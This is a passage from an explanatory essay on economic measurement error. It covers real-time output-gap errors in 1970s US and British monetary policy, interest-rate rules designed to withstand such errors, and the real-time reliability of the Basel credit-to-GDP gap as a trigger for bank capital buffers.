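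| Estimate of the gap | Used in early 1972 | Used in mid-1975 | Rule's rate for 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, real time | −6.7% | −16.2% | 6.6% |
| Straight-line trend, real time | −2.2% | −10.8% | 9.3% |
| Okun's law, natural rate from research | −2.4% | −10.2% | 9.6% |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter, data of the time | 0.0% | −5.9% | 11.7% |
| Congressional Budget Office, revised | −1.3% | −5.0% | 12.2% |

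The actual rate in 1975 was 6.4 points below what the rule recommends with revised data. Mismeasurement accounts for 5.6 of those points if officials believed the Council, and 2.6 if they believed the academic research. In the second case, the Federal Reserve set the rate 3.8 points below what the rule recommended even on the information it had. The choice between the two sources matters more for early 1972, because the gap from Okun's law was only about a point too low. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell conclude that policy was too loose by the standards of the day.

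Their alternative also has weaknesses. Two of the four papers behind the 5.5% figure came out in 1976 and 1977, after the 1975 decisions. Economists did not have the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which other critics of Orphanides prefer, until the early 1980s.

Officials may have trusted the official gap estimates at first and discounted them later. During 1976 the federal funds rate was about two points above the rate the rule prescribed using real-time data. The rule would have prescribed that higher rate if the gap had been four points smaller, which was the size of the Council's revision in January 1977. Orphanides suggests that policymakers anticipated the revision. If so, they had stopped taking the official series at face value by 1976, as Taylor claimed, although perhaps not much earlier.

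There is far less disagreement about whether the estimates were wrong. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell agree that economists missed the productivity slowdown, and their preferred gap for 1975 is still twice the revised one. The revised figure is also an estimate, but it would have to change a great deal for the Council's to be right.

### Whether the policy was sound apart from the gap

When inflation rises by one point, a central bank has to raise its interest rate by more than one point. Otherwise the inflation-adjusted rate falls, which makes borrowing cheaper and raises inflation further. The Taylor rule meets this condition by raising the rate 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000) estimated that the Federal Reserve's response before 1979 was less than one point. If they are right, policy would have been unsound even with an accurate measure of the gap,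 because it let a rise in expected inflation cause the inflation that people expected.

The estimated response of the Federal Reserve's interest rate to inflation depends heavily on the data. With revised figures, Nelson got 0.47 or 0.67, depending on whether the rule used past or expected inflation. Orphanides used the official output gaps of the time and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts and got 1.64, which would clear policymakers of responding too weakly to inflation. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell used real-time output gaps measured from a straight-line trend, and got 0.95 for 1969 to 1979 with the inflation rates known at the time and 1.32 with forecasts. They don't count the higher estimate in the Federal Reserve's favour, because its inflation forecasts were consistently too low during and after both recessions, and they argue that a central bank that responds firmly to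 forecasts of low inflation has not stabilised inflation.

The low inflation forecasts, however, may have come from the same error in potential output. Orphanides argues that this error led staff to see too much slack and so to expect inflation to fall. Such an error appears as a weak policy response in an estimate that uses known inflation, but as bad information in one that uses forecasts.

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell also find that the Federal Reserve responded too strongly to the gap. The Taylor rule gives the gap a weight of 0.5, but they estimate 0.7 with a straight-line trend and about 1.0 with a quadratic one. With a gap of −10%, those weights put the interest rate 2 and 5 percentage points lower than a weight of 0.5 would. A heavier weight also increases the effect of any error in measuring the gap.

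Nelson has a different objection to Clarida, Galí and Gertler. They suggest that the 1973 oil shock raised expectations, but much of the rise in British inflation came before it.

### A mistaken theory of inflation

Nelson's own explanation is that policymakers thought interest rates had little to do with inflation. He uses 22 American and 12 British newspapers to trace the "cost-push" view that rising prices came from union wage demands, oil producers, bad harvests and, later, a falling dollar. Governments that held this view used wage and price controls to fight inflation and reserved monetary policy for supporting output and jobs. The United States and Britain both combined controls or other direct measures with easy money in the early 1970s. As late as July 1978, William Miller, Burns's successor as chairman, testified that "monetary policy cannot do the job alone". Nelson sees some support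 for this account in a 2002 paper by Romer and Romer.

This theory predicts low interest rates whether or not the gap is measured correctly, so it weakens the case that mismeasurement caused the inflation. Nelson still treats mismeasurement as a supplementary cause that can account for a sizable "chunk" of the rise in inflation.

The theory also helps explain why the measurement error lasted so long. Lars Svensson had argued that officials could not have believed the published gaps, since they would have inferred from years of high inflation that there was less slack than those gaps implied. Nelson answers that high inflation is evidence about the gap only to someone who thinks the gap drives inflation. An official who blamed unions and oil producers could watch prices rise 11% in a year and see no reason to doubt that the gap was large and negative.

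Two of the officials later put much of the blame on mismeasurement. Burns named the delay in recognising the higher natural rate and the productivity slowdown as two major factors. Herbert Stein, a member and later chairman of the Council under President Nixon, called the belief in a 4% natural rate "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA". Former officials have an obvious reason to blame an honest mistake about data rather than a failure of will, though Stein was admitting an error by his own institution.

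### The same error in Britain

Britain had no official gap series, so Nelson and Nikolov (2001), in *UK inflation in the 1970s and 1980s*, inferred one from budget speeches, Treasury statements and the first published output figures. The Treasury controlled interest rates until 1997, so we can be more confident than in the American case that the people setting rates held these views. The April 1976 budget assumed that output was about 7.5% below capacity, when in retrospect it was 0.7% below.

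In the 1970s the real-time gap was 7.1 points too low on average. Later upward revisions to output account for 4.1 points of this error, and overestimates of potential account for the other 3.0. Nelson and Nikolov put the errors into a small model of the economy in which the central bank follows the Taylor rule. Because the rule gives equal weight to the gap and to inflation above target, average inflation overshoots the target by the full average error, as in the 8% example. They therefore estimate that mismeasurement accounted for 3.0 to 7.1 points of the decade's average inflation of 12.6%. The lower figure assumes that policymakers foresaw every revision to output. For the 1980s, the estimate is 0.7 to 5.5 points of average inflation of 7.5%.

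These figures show what the error would have done under an otherwise sound policy, which Britain did not have. In 1975, when inflation reached about 25%, the Taylor rule implied an interest rate above 35% even with real-time data. The actual rate never exceeded 11%. In a later paper, Nelson and Nikolov argue that policymakers' failure to recognise that monetary policy could control inflation played a major role, alongside the errors in the gap.

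### Judging old decisions by new data

Orphanides' argument that policy rules should be estimated with the data officials had at the time has won wider agreement than his account of the inflation. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, who reject his choice of gap, describe using real-time data to estimate Taylor rules as almost universally accepted. An economist who fits a rule to revised data estimates how officials responded to numbers they never saw. Orphanides showed in a study first circulated in 1998 that this can mislead even for a calm period. Between 1987 and 1992, rules based on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts described its decisions better than standard Taylor rules did, but this was hard to see in the revised data.

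Revised data are still the better guide to a decision's economic effects. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, historians need to know what the decision-makers believed, and the record for the 1970s is incomplete. No series of the Federal Reserve's own estimates of potential output survives from those years, so economists still disagree about whether its officials saw an output gap of −16% or −10% in mid-1975.

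## Interest-rate rules tested against mismeasurement

Whether Federal Reserve officials in 1975 believed the output gap was −16% or −10%, they were badly wrong, and the Taylor rule would have passed half of the error on to the interest rate. Economists have since asked whether another rule would do less damage with equally inaccurate estimates. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, built a small model of the US economy, gave its central bank the kind of mistaken estimates that real central banks make, and compared how the economy fared under different rules.

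### How an error reaches the interest rate

Orphanides and Williams use the unemployment gap, which is the unemployment rate minus its natural rate, and treat one point of it as equivalent to two points of output gap with the opposite sign. Their general formula contains the Taylor rule as a special case:

$$f_t = \theta_f f_{t-1} + (1-\theta_f)(\hat r^*_t + \pi_t) + \theta_\pi(\pi_t - \pi^*) + \theta_u(u_t - \hat u^*_t) + \theta_{\Delta u}(u_t - u_{t-1})$$

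Here $f_t$ is the interest rate in quarter $t$, $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\pi^*$ is the inflation target and $u_t$ is the unemployment rate. The neutral interest rate is $r^*$ and the natural rate of unemployment is $u^*$. A hat on either of these two marks the central bank's estimate of it.

The central bank chooses the four θ settings. $\theta_f$ determines how much of last quarter's interest rate carries over. $\theta_\pi$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{\Delta u}$ determine how strongly the bank responds to inflation above target, to the unemployment gap, and to the change in unemployment since last quarter, respectively. The two unemployment settings are negative because higher unemployment calls for a lower rate. The formula is the original Taylor rule when $\theta_f$ and $\theta_{\Delta u}$ are zero, $\theta_\pi$ is 0.5 and $\theta_u$ is −1.

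Subtracting the rate that the formula would give with the true values from the rate it gives with the estimates leaves the policy error:

$$\text{policy error} = (1-\theta_f)(\hat r^* - r^*) + \theta_u(u^* - \hat u^*)$$

Suppose the central bank thinks the natural rate of unemployment is 4% when it is actually 6%. Under the original Taylor rule, this error changes the second term by −1 × 2, so the interest rate is two points too low. If the bank's estimate of the neutral rate is also a point too low, the error in the first term lowers the interest rate by another point.

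Moving $\theta_f$ towards 1 shrinks the first term, because the bank then adjusts last quarter's rate and relies less on its estimate of the neutral rate. Moving $\theta_u$ towards zero shrinks the second. Setting $\theta_f$ to exactly 1 and $\theta_u$ to exactly zero removes both errors and leaves a difference rule, which responds to changes in a quantity and not to its estimated level:

$$f_t = f_{t-1} + \theta_\pi(\pi_t - \pi^*) + \theta_{\Delta u}(u_t - u_{t-1})$$

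The rule still compares inflation with a fixed level, but that level is the bank's own target, so the bank doesn't have to estimate it. In the model, the best settings are 0.35 for inflation and −5.96 for the change in unemployment. If inflation is 3% against a target of 2%, and unemployment rises from 5.0% to 5.1%, the rule gives 0.35 − 0.60, a cut of about a quarter of a percentage point. Because the rule uses only the change in unemployment, the bank doesn't have to judge whether 5.1% is high or low.

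Intermediate settings have a drawback that the policy error formula leaves out. Last quarter's interest rate includes last quarter's error, so a bank that carries over most of the old rate also carries over the old error. A pure difference rule avoids this, but it also discards any accurate information in the estimates of the gap.

### The best response to a noisy number

Orphanides and Williams illustrate the value of a noisy estimate with a much simpler problem. A decision-maker must choose an action $c$ to match a quantity $x$ that nobody can observe, such as an output gap or an AI model's true ability. The loss is the square of the miss, $(x-c)^2$. The decision-maker sees only a signal, $z = x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise are independent and both average zero. If the action is a fixed fraction θ of the signal, the expected loss is

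$$(1-\theta)^2\sigma_x^2 + \theta^2\sigma_\eta^2$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of $x$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first part is the cost of responding too little to $x$, and the second is the cost of responding to noise. The fraction that minimises the total is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

With equal variances, κ is 0.5, so the best response to a measured gap of −4% is the one that would suit a true gap of −2%. Responding less strongly to a number because it contains measurement error is called attenuation. If both variances equal 1, the expected loss is 0.5 with the half-strength response and 1 with either a full response or no response.

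This calculation assumes that the decision-maker knows how noisy the signal is. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of the noise is either $\sigma_\eta - s_\eta$ or $\sigma_\eta + s_\eta$, with equal probability. Suppose also that the signal may understate or exaggerate $x$, so that $z = \xi x + \text{noise}$, where ξ is either $1 - s_\xi$ or $1 + s_\xi$. The best fraction is now

$$\theta = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{(1+s_\xi^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + s_\eta^2}$$

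The denominator is the average square of the signal. Both kinds of uncertainty increase it, but neither makes the signal follow $x$ more closely, so the best response falls. With both variances at 1 and both uncertainty terms at 0.5, the best response is 1/(1.25 + 1.25) = 0.4, so the best action after a reading of −4% is the one that would suit −1.6%. Taking the signal at face value now has an expected loss of 1.5, which is worse than ignoring it.

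### Certainty equivalence and why it fails here

Certainty equivalence, a standard result in economics, seems to contradict this. It means that a decision-maker should act on the best estimate of an unknown quantity as if it were the true value. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy*, show that this holds for a central bank if the economy is linear, losses are quadratic, and the bank and the public have the same information. Greater uncertainty about the output gap then does not change how strongly the bank should respond to its best estimate. They present this as a reply to Orphanides, who had argued from 1970s data that a central bank does better if it ignores uncertain gap figures and responds only to inflation.

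Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the best estimate from the raw reading. In the simple problem with equal variances, the best estimate of $x$ after a reading of −4% is −2%, so a full response to the estimate is the same action as a half-strength response to the reading. Svensson and Woodford build the caution into the estimate by giving a noisy indicator less weight, and then respond to the estimate in full.

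Swanson (2000), in *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules*, works out how measurement noise should affect a central bank's response to several indicators. Suppose the bank estimates how overheated the economy is from its previous forecast, the measured output gap and inflation, all equally reliable. Swanson's formula gives each a weight of one third. If the noise variance of the gap measure becomes four times as large, the weight on the gap falls to one ninth and the other two rise to four ninths each. The bank should therefore respond less to the measured gap and more to inflation, although its response to its best estimate of overheating hasn't changed.

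Swanson points out that a bank should shrink a published figure this way only if the revisions to it are noise rather than news. Revisions to real-time output gaps looked more like noise for most of the methods Orphanides and van Norden tested.

Certainty equivalence fails for the rules that Orphanides and Williams study, partly because it applies only to a fully optimal policy, which uses all the relevant information. In the Federal Reserve's main economic model, such a policy would have to respond to hundreds of variables. A rule with two or three inputs omits most of that information, so its best settings depend on how noisy the inputs are.

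The result also requires the bank to know the process that generates the natural rates and the errors, because it needs this to work out the best estimate. Orphanides and Williams consider this unrealistic. The estimates they collected for the natural rate of unemployment in 1970 ranged from 4.2% to 6.5%, even with three decades of hindsight. A bank that doesn't know which estimation method is right has a reason to respond more cautiously even after it has adjusted for noise, as in the step from 0.5 to 0.4.

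### Six rules in a model economy

Orphanides and Williams estimated their model on US data from 1969 to 2002. Inflation in it depends on past inflation, expected inflation and the unemployment gap. The unemployment gap depends on its own past, its expected future, and how far the inflation-adjusted interest rate is from neutral. People in the model know which rule the bank follows and form their expectations accordingly. The bank tries to minimise

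$$\text{loss} = 0.2\,\text{Var}(\pi-\pi^*) + 0.8\,\text{Var}(u-u^*) + 0.05\,\text{Var}(\Delta f)$$

where the last term penalises large changes in the interest rate. Because a point of unemployment counts as two points of output, the first two weights treat inflation and the output gap as equally important.

A number $s$ sets the size of the bank's errors in estimating the two natural rates. At $s = 0$, the bank knows both rates. At $s = 1$, the baseline, it uses the right statistical method and lacks only later data. Its typical error is then 0.66 percentage points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.44 percentage points for the neutral interest rate, and more than 90% of each error carries over to the next quarter.

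The baseline is probably too optimistic, because a real central bank doesn't know which method is right. Orphanides and Williams compared the real-time estimates from each of six methods with the retrospective estimates from all six. In the worst pairing, the typical error for natural unemployment was 1.34 points, about twice the baseline, or $s = 2$. They included $s = 3$ to allow for uncertainty about the methods' parameters as well.

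"Tuned" in the table means that Orphanides and Williams chose the settings that minimise the loss at the stated error size. Lower losses are better.

| Rule | Loss at s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule, original settings | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor rule tuned for no error | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Taylor rule tuned for baseline error | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.76 |
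| General formula tuned for no error | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| General formula tuned for baseline error | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The Taylor rule tuned for perfect data does a little better than the original when the data are perfect, but about three times worse at the baseline level of measurement error. Its coefficient on the unemployment gap is −3.81, nearly four times the original, so it magnifies errors in the gap nearly four times as much. When Orphanides and Williams tuned the rule for baseline error, the response to unemployment weakened to −1.23 and the response to inflation rose from 0.31 to 1.37. Swanson's formula predicts the same shift from the noisy input (unemployment) to the reliable one (inflation).

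The difference rule has the same loss in every column because it doesn't use estimates of the natural rates. Its loss is 1.46, against 1.23 for the best rule with perfect knowledge, so ignoring the natural rates adds little to the loss in this model. But the general formula tuned for baseline error does slightly better than the difference rule at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, and only slightly worse at $s = 2$. This rule still responds slightly to the unemployment gap (−0.23) and carries over 97% of last quarter's rate. A central bank can therefore get most of the protection against mismeasurement while still responding to the gap.

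Nearly all the damage shows up in inflation. With the Taylor rule tuned for perfect data, the baseline error raises the standard deviation of inflation from 2.05 to 7.15 points, but that of the unemployment gap only from 0.61 to 0.71. Janet Yellen, a former Federal Reserve governor who commented on the paper when it appeared, suggested that the cause is the one in the earlier 8% example, where a lasting error in the gap keeps inflation away from its target. For the general formula, the miss is:

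$$\pi - \pi^* = \frac{1-\theta_f}{\theta_\pi}(r^* - \hat r^*) - \frac{\theta_u}{\theta_\pi}(u^* - \hat u^*)$$

For the Taylor rule tuned for perfect data, $\theta_u/\theta_\pi$ is −3.81/0.31, or about −12. If the bank's estimate of natural unemployment is half a point too low, inflation settles about 6 points above target. With the settings tuned for baseline error, the same mistake adds less than half a point to inflation. Under the difference rule both terms are zero, because the bank keeps raising the interest rate as long as inflation stays above target and unemployment is steady.

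Orphanides and Williams also simulated a shock like that of the 1970s, in which both natural rates rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years and the bank recognises this only slowly. Under the general formula tuned for perfect data, inflation peaked nearly 7 points above target and was still almost 3 points above it after seven years. The original Taylor rule held the peak to 3 points. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first but returned to target much sooner.

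### Too much caution costs less than too little

In these tests, a central bank's loss rises far more when it underestimates the error in its data than when it overestimates it. If the bank tunes the Taylor rule for baseline error and its data turn out to be perfect, its loss is 2.02, compared with 1.54 for a rule tuned for perfect data, so the excess caution adds 0.48. If it tunes the rule for perfect data and faces baseline error, its loss is 11.11, compared with 2.56 for a rule tuned for that error. This adds 8.55, about 18 times as much. With the general formula, the two increases are 0.17 and 3.31, a similar ratio.

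The simple noisy-signal problem helps explain the asymmetry. Let $x$ have variance 1 and the noise have variance $N$. Someone who assumes no noise responds fully to the signal and has an expected loss of $N$. Someone who assumes $N = 1$ responds at half strength and has an expected loss of $0.25 + 0.25N$.

| True noise variance | Loss from full response | Loss from half response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
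| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.50 |

A person who is too cautious loses at most the variance of $x$, here 1, which is the loss from ignoring the signal completely, but the loss from overconfidence grows without limit as the noise increases.

A bank unsure about the size of its errors should therefore plan for errors larger than the average it expects. Orphanides and Williams considered a bank that thinks every value of $s$ from 0 to 2 is equally likely, an average of 1. Its best settings were closer to those for a known $s$ of 2 than to those for a known $s$ of 1. If the bank had no idea how large $s$ might be and wanted to protect itself against the worst case, it would choose the difference rule.

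### The Federal Reserve's larger model

An earlier study, *Errors in the Measurement of the Output Gap and the Design of Monetary Policy* (Orphanides, Porter and colleagues, 1999), made a stronger case for keeping the output gap. It used FRB/US, the large model of the economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. Its error sizes come from actual revisions. The moderate case matches revisions to the output gap from 1980 to 1994, and the large case matches those from 1966 to 1994, which include the 1970s. The small case uses revisions to capacity utilisation, a measure of how intensively factories are running. The table gives the best settings for a central bank that dislikes swings in output and inflation equally.

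| Errors in the gap | Typical error (points) | Response to output gap | Response to inflation | Share of last quarter's rate carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Small | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Large | 3.77 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The best immediate response to the gap falls by more than half but never reaches zero. Orphanides and colleagues then compared these gap rules with rules that respond to the difference between output growth and its estimated trend. The gap rules did better with moderate errors, and the growth rules tended to do better with large ones. The typical error in the growth measure was similar in both periods, at 0.83 points in the moderate case and 1.04 in the large one. A mistake about trend growth adds to the error in the gap every year, as it did in the 1970s, but does not build up in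 the growth measure.

Attenuation undid only part of the damage from measurement error. With moderate errors, retuning the rules made inflation noticeably steadier but did little to reduce swings in output. A central bank that can't measure the output gap accurately can avoid responding to false readings, but it still can't offset true movements it doesn't detect.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how much of last quarter's interest rate the bank should carry over. As errors grow, the best share falls in FRB/US but rises towards 1 in the smaller model. Orphanides and colleagues explain the FRB/US result by noting that past gaps remain uncertain too, so a rate based on them is a poorer guide. The results probably differ because the FRB/US simulations put no error into the neutral interest rate. In the smaller model the bank misjudges that rate as well, and carrying over the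 old rate protects it from this mistake.

The FRB/US results may also overstate the value of responding to the output gap. The simulations assume the bank knows the statistical pattern of its errors and that those errors are unrelated to the shocks hitting the economy. Orphanides and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic, since the errors of the 1970s came partly from a failure to notice the productivity slowdown. The smaller model keeps the historical correlations between errors and shocks.

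### When a difference rule does badly

The difference rule owes much of its success to expectations. In the baseline model, people know that the bank will keep raising rates while inflation is above target, so long-term rates respond as soon as the increases begin. Orphanides and Williams also tried a model in which these expectations matter much less and inflation depends mostly on its own past. The best difference rule for that model had a loss of 5.13. The general formula tuned for perfect data had a loss of 2.19 without errors and 3.54 at $s = 2$, and it did worse than the difference rule only at $s = 3$, where its loss was 5.24. It was still right in that model to respond less to the gap when errors were larger, so attenuation is a safer conclusion than the difference rule.

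Results from other models are also mixed. Orphanides and Williams (2005) found in *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* that difference rules also work well when the public and the central bank are both still learning how the economy behaves. *Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* tests rules in a moderately nonlinear model, where overheating does more harm than in a linear one. In that model, rules that carry over much of the previous interest rate performed very poorly, especially when errors in estimates of the natural rate of unemployment persisted. Conventional Taylor rules also performed very poorly.

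In *Output Gaps and Robust Monetary Policy Rules*, Billi (2020) compared rules that are robust to persistent measurement error and found that a central bank should focus on inflation if interest rates can fall without limit. If rates cannot go below zero, the bank does substantially better by stabilising nominal GDP, the value of output at current prices.

Some critics object that a difference rule discards useful information. In *Monetary policy in real time*, Olsen, Qvigstad and Røisland give the example of a recession in which inflation is on target and unemployment is high but has begun to fall. The rule calls for higher interest rates because unemployment is falling, although it is well above its natural rate and the economy still needs support.

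Yellen had seen policymakers reason this way. When she joined the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee in August 1994, its members were raising rates and looking for signs of a slowdown before stopping. She worried that they would go too far, because interest rates take a long time to affect the economy. She found the Taylor rule a useful corrective because it put the appropriate rate at around 6%, and the increases did end at 6%. By her calculation, the difference rule would have pushed the rate into double digits by 1996. She conceded that this calculation was a little unfair, since it ignores how the economy would have responded to the higher rates.

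Another commentator, Jonathan Parker, argued that economists could produce better estimates instead of giving up on them. The methods that Orphanides and Williams tested mostly smooth past data and leave out known causes of unemployment, such as the age of the workforce. Parker tried Robert Shimer's method of inferring the natural rate from the unemployment of men aged 35 to 64, and found little difference between its real-time and retrospective estimates. He acknowledged that this stability doesn't prove the estimates are correct. In the general discussion, Gregory Mankiw pointed out that the two approaches are closer than they look, because a bank that compares unemployment with its average over recent years, and not just with last quarter, is already using a rough estimate of the natural rate.

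Growth rates are also revised. In June 2002, Norway revised its estimate of mainland economic growth in 1999 from 1.1% to 2.7%. Until then, a rule based on output growth would have responded to the wrong figure. A rule based on registered unemployment avoids this problem in Norway, where the figures are a full count, published within days and not revised.

Olsen and colleagues, who worked at Norway's central bank, checked how closely several rules matched what the Taylor rule would have recommended with revised data. A rule using the change in unemployment did not come much closer than the Taylor rule with unrevised data, at least after 1998. A rule using the gap between unemployment and its 1990s average came far closer. However, a bank setting rates in 1996 could not have calculated that average, because it did not yet know unemployment for the rest of the decade.

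Even the general advice to respond cautiously has exceptions. Money and Banking's *Living with Uncertainty* notes that a central bank unsure how long a shock will last may need to respond more strongly than usual. The argument for responding less strongly applies when the main uncertainty is about the measurement itself.

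## The credit-to-GDP gap as a trigger for bank capital buffers

Bank regulators have a rule that is more like an AI safety trigger than the Taylor rule is. When lending has outgrown the economy by a large enough margin, they can require banks to hold more capital, which is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how the buffer works. The Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, introduced the buffer after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Banks build it up during a credit boom, and regulators release it when the boom ends so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

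### How the guide turns credit into capital

The guide starts from the ratio of credit to GDP, where credit means all the debt of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent the money. This ratio tends to rise over decades as financial systems develop, so the guide subtracts a trend:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{credit}}{\text{GDP}} \times 100 - \text{trend}$$

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, with a much stiffer setting than economists use for output because credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. The filter is one-sided, which means that each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter. If the gap is 2 points or less, the buffer is zero. If it is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's assets in which riskier ones count for more. Between the two lines it rises steadily:

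$$\text{buffer} = 2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap} - 2}{8}$$

In the first quarter of 2006, British households and companies owed £1,708.1 billion and GDP was £1,271.4 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points and the formula gives a buffer of 2.5 × 4.2/8, or 1.31%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed another £1.31 billion of capital. The table applies the same formula to other quarters.

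| UK quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |

Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer. Britain's credit-to-GDP gap reached the upper threshold in the third quarter of 2006, so the full buffer might not have taken effect until the third quarter of 2007, as the crisis began.

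The Committee chose the two lines by looking at past banking crises. It wanted the gap to cross the lower line two or three years before a crisis, to give banks time to raise capital, but to stay below it in normal times. It also wanted the buffer to be full before the worst crises. In 18 of the 24 crises in its data, the average gap three years beforehand was above 2 points. Those 18 include all nine very severe crises and seven of the nine others with domestic causes, but only two of the six that came mainly through banks' exposure to other countries.

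The buffer rises gradually between the two thresholds, so a one-point error in the gap changes it by at most 0.31 percentage points, whereas under a rule with a single threshold the same error could switch the whole requirement on or off.

### How much the credit gap was revised

Errors in the American credit gap have been much larger than one point. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) repeated Orphanides and van Norden's exercise with credit in place of output. They collected 63 quarterly vintages of US data, from 1995 to 2010, and estimated the trend in 11 ways, including the Basel method.

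Most of the revision to the credit-to-GDP gap came from later data changing the estimated trend, an end-of-sample problem that also affects the output gap. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures made little difference. Edge and Meisenzahl could therefore extend the comparison back to 1980 by cutting off the 2010 data at each quarter in turn.

For most methods of estimating the gap, revisions were about as large as the gap. With the Basel method, the root mean square revision was 5.36 points, and the standard deviation of the final gap was 6.35. Between the buffer's lower and upper thresholds, an error of 5.36 points changes the buffer by 1.7 percentage points, two-thirds of its full range. The real-time gap averaged about 2.6 points too high and had the wrong sign in 27% of quarters. Waiting a year would have removed little of the error, since the typical revision over the first year was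 1.47 points.

To see how these errors would affect decisions, Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that regulators act when the gap is in the top tenth of its historical range. With the Basel method, the real-time gap was above that line in 91% of the quarters in which the final gap was. But of the quarters in which the real-time gap was above the line, the final gap was also above it in only 40%. These figures imply that the real-time gap would have triggered action in about 2.3 times as many quarters as the final data would justify.

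Edge and Meisenzahl then estimated the effect of acting on a false trigger in the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, when several methods gave one. In the 2001 quarter, raising the capital requirement by 2 percentage points would have left US banks $24.4 billion short of capital. Earlier research had found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital, which implies a $45 billion reduction in lending.

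The higher estimate uses a figure of $3.16 for shortfalls that regulation causes. It also assumes that banks want to hold another percentage point above the new requirement, which adds $34.4 billion to the shortfall:

$$24.4 \times 3.16 + 34.4 \times 1.86 \approx \$141 \text{ billion}$$

For 2003 the range is $53 billion to $162 billion. The last quarter of 2001 was also the bottom of a recession. Inflation-adjusted bank lending stayed flat over the following year, but with the higher estimate it would have shrunk, much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. Loan interest rates would probably have risen very little. Edge and Meisenzahl did not estimate how much the extra capital would have helped in a crisis.

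### Judging the trigger by the first number

Much of the research behind the guide came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared several indicators and found that the credit gap worked best for deciding when to build up capital. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the BIS (2014) answered critics of the gap in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accept that the gap is revised, but argue that a trigger should be judged on whether its first reading predicts banking crises, not on whether that reading is later revised. Their reasons are that the gap is meant to warn of crises and that regulators have only the first reading when they decide.

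The credit gap's score for predicting crises is the probability that the gap was higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quarter that did not come before one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, the credit gap had the best score from five years to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better.

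Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also ran the filter with later data that regulators could not have had. This revised gap predicted crises better than the one-sided gap only when a crisis was less than a year away, which is too late for banks to raise capital. At longer horizons, the one-sided gap did much better.

The American false triggers suggest why. Credit kept growing faster than the economy after 2003, so a filter that includes the later figures estimates a higher trend for the earlier years, and lending in 2003 looks closer to normal. The revision removed a warning that turned out to be useful. The crisis began 17 quarters after the mid-2003 alarm, within the five-year window that Drehmann and Tsatsaronis use. The late-2001 alarm came 23 quarters before the crisis, slightly too early to count.

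In the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap averaged 7.5 percentage points in 2001 and stayed above 7 in every year until the crisis. A regulator following the guide would have required a buffer of at least 1.7% throughout. This would still have reduced lending in 2002, but banks would have entered the crisis with more capital.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis therefore seem right about the test. Their approach can also work with a biased measure. A real-time gap that is usually 2.6 points too high can still serve as a trigger if regulators set the threshold using real-time gaps, because the threshold then allows for the bias. The trigger would go wrong if they set the threshold using revised gaps and compared real-time gaps with it.

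Their evidence that the credit gap passes the test is weaker, because they applied a one-sided filter to recent versions of the data rather than to the numbers regulators first saw. This probably matters little for the United States, where Edge and Meisenzahl found that data corrections were small, and studies of Norway and South Africa agree. It could matter more where statisticians have changed the definition of credit. In 1998 such a change moved the Japanese ratio by about 10 points, and in simulations an uncorrected jump of that size affects the gap for more than 20 years.

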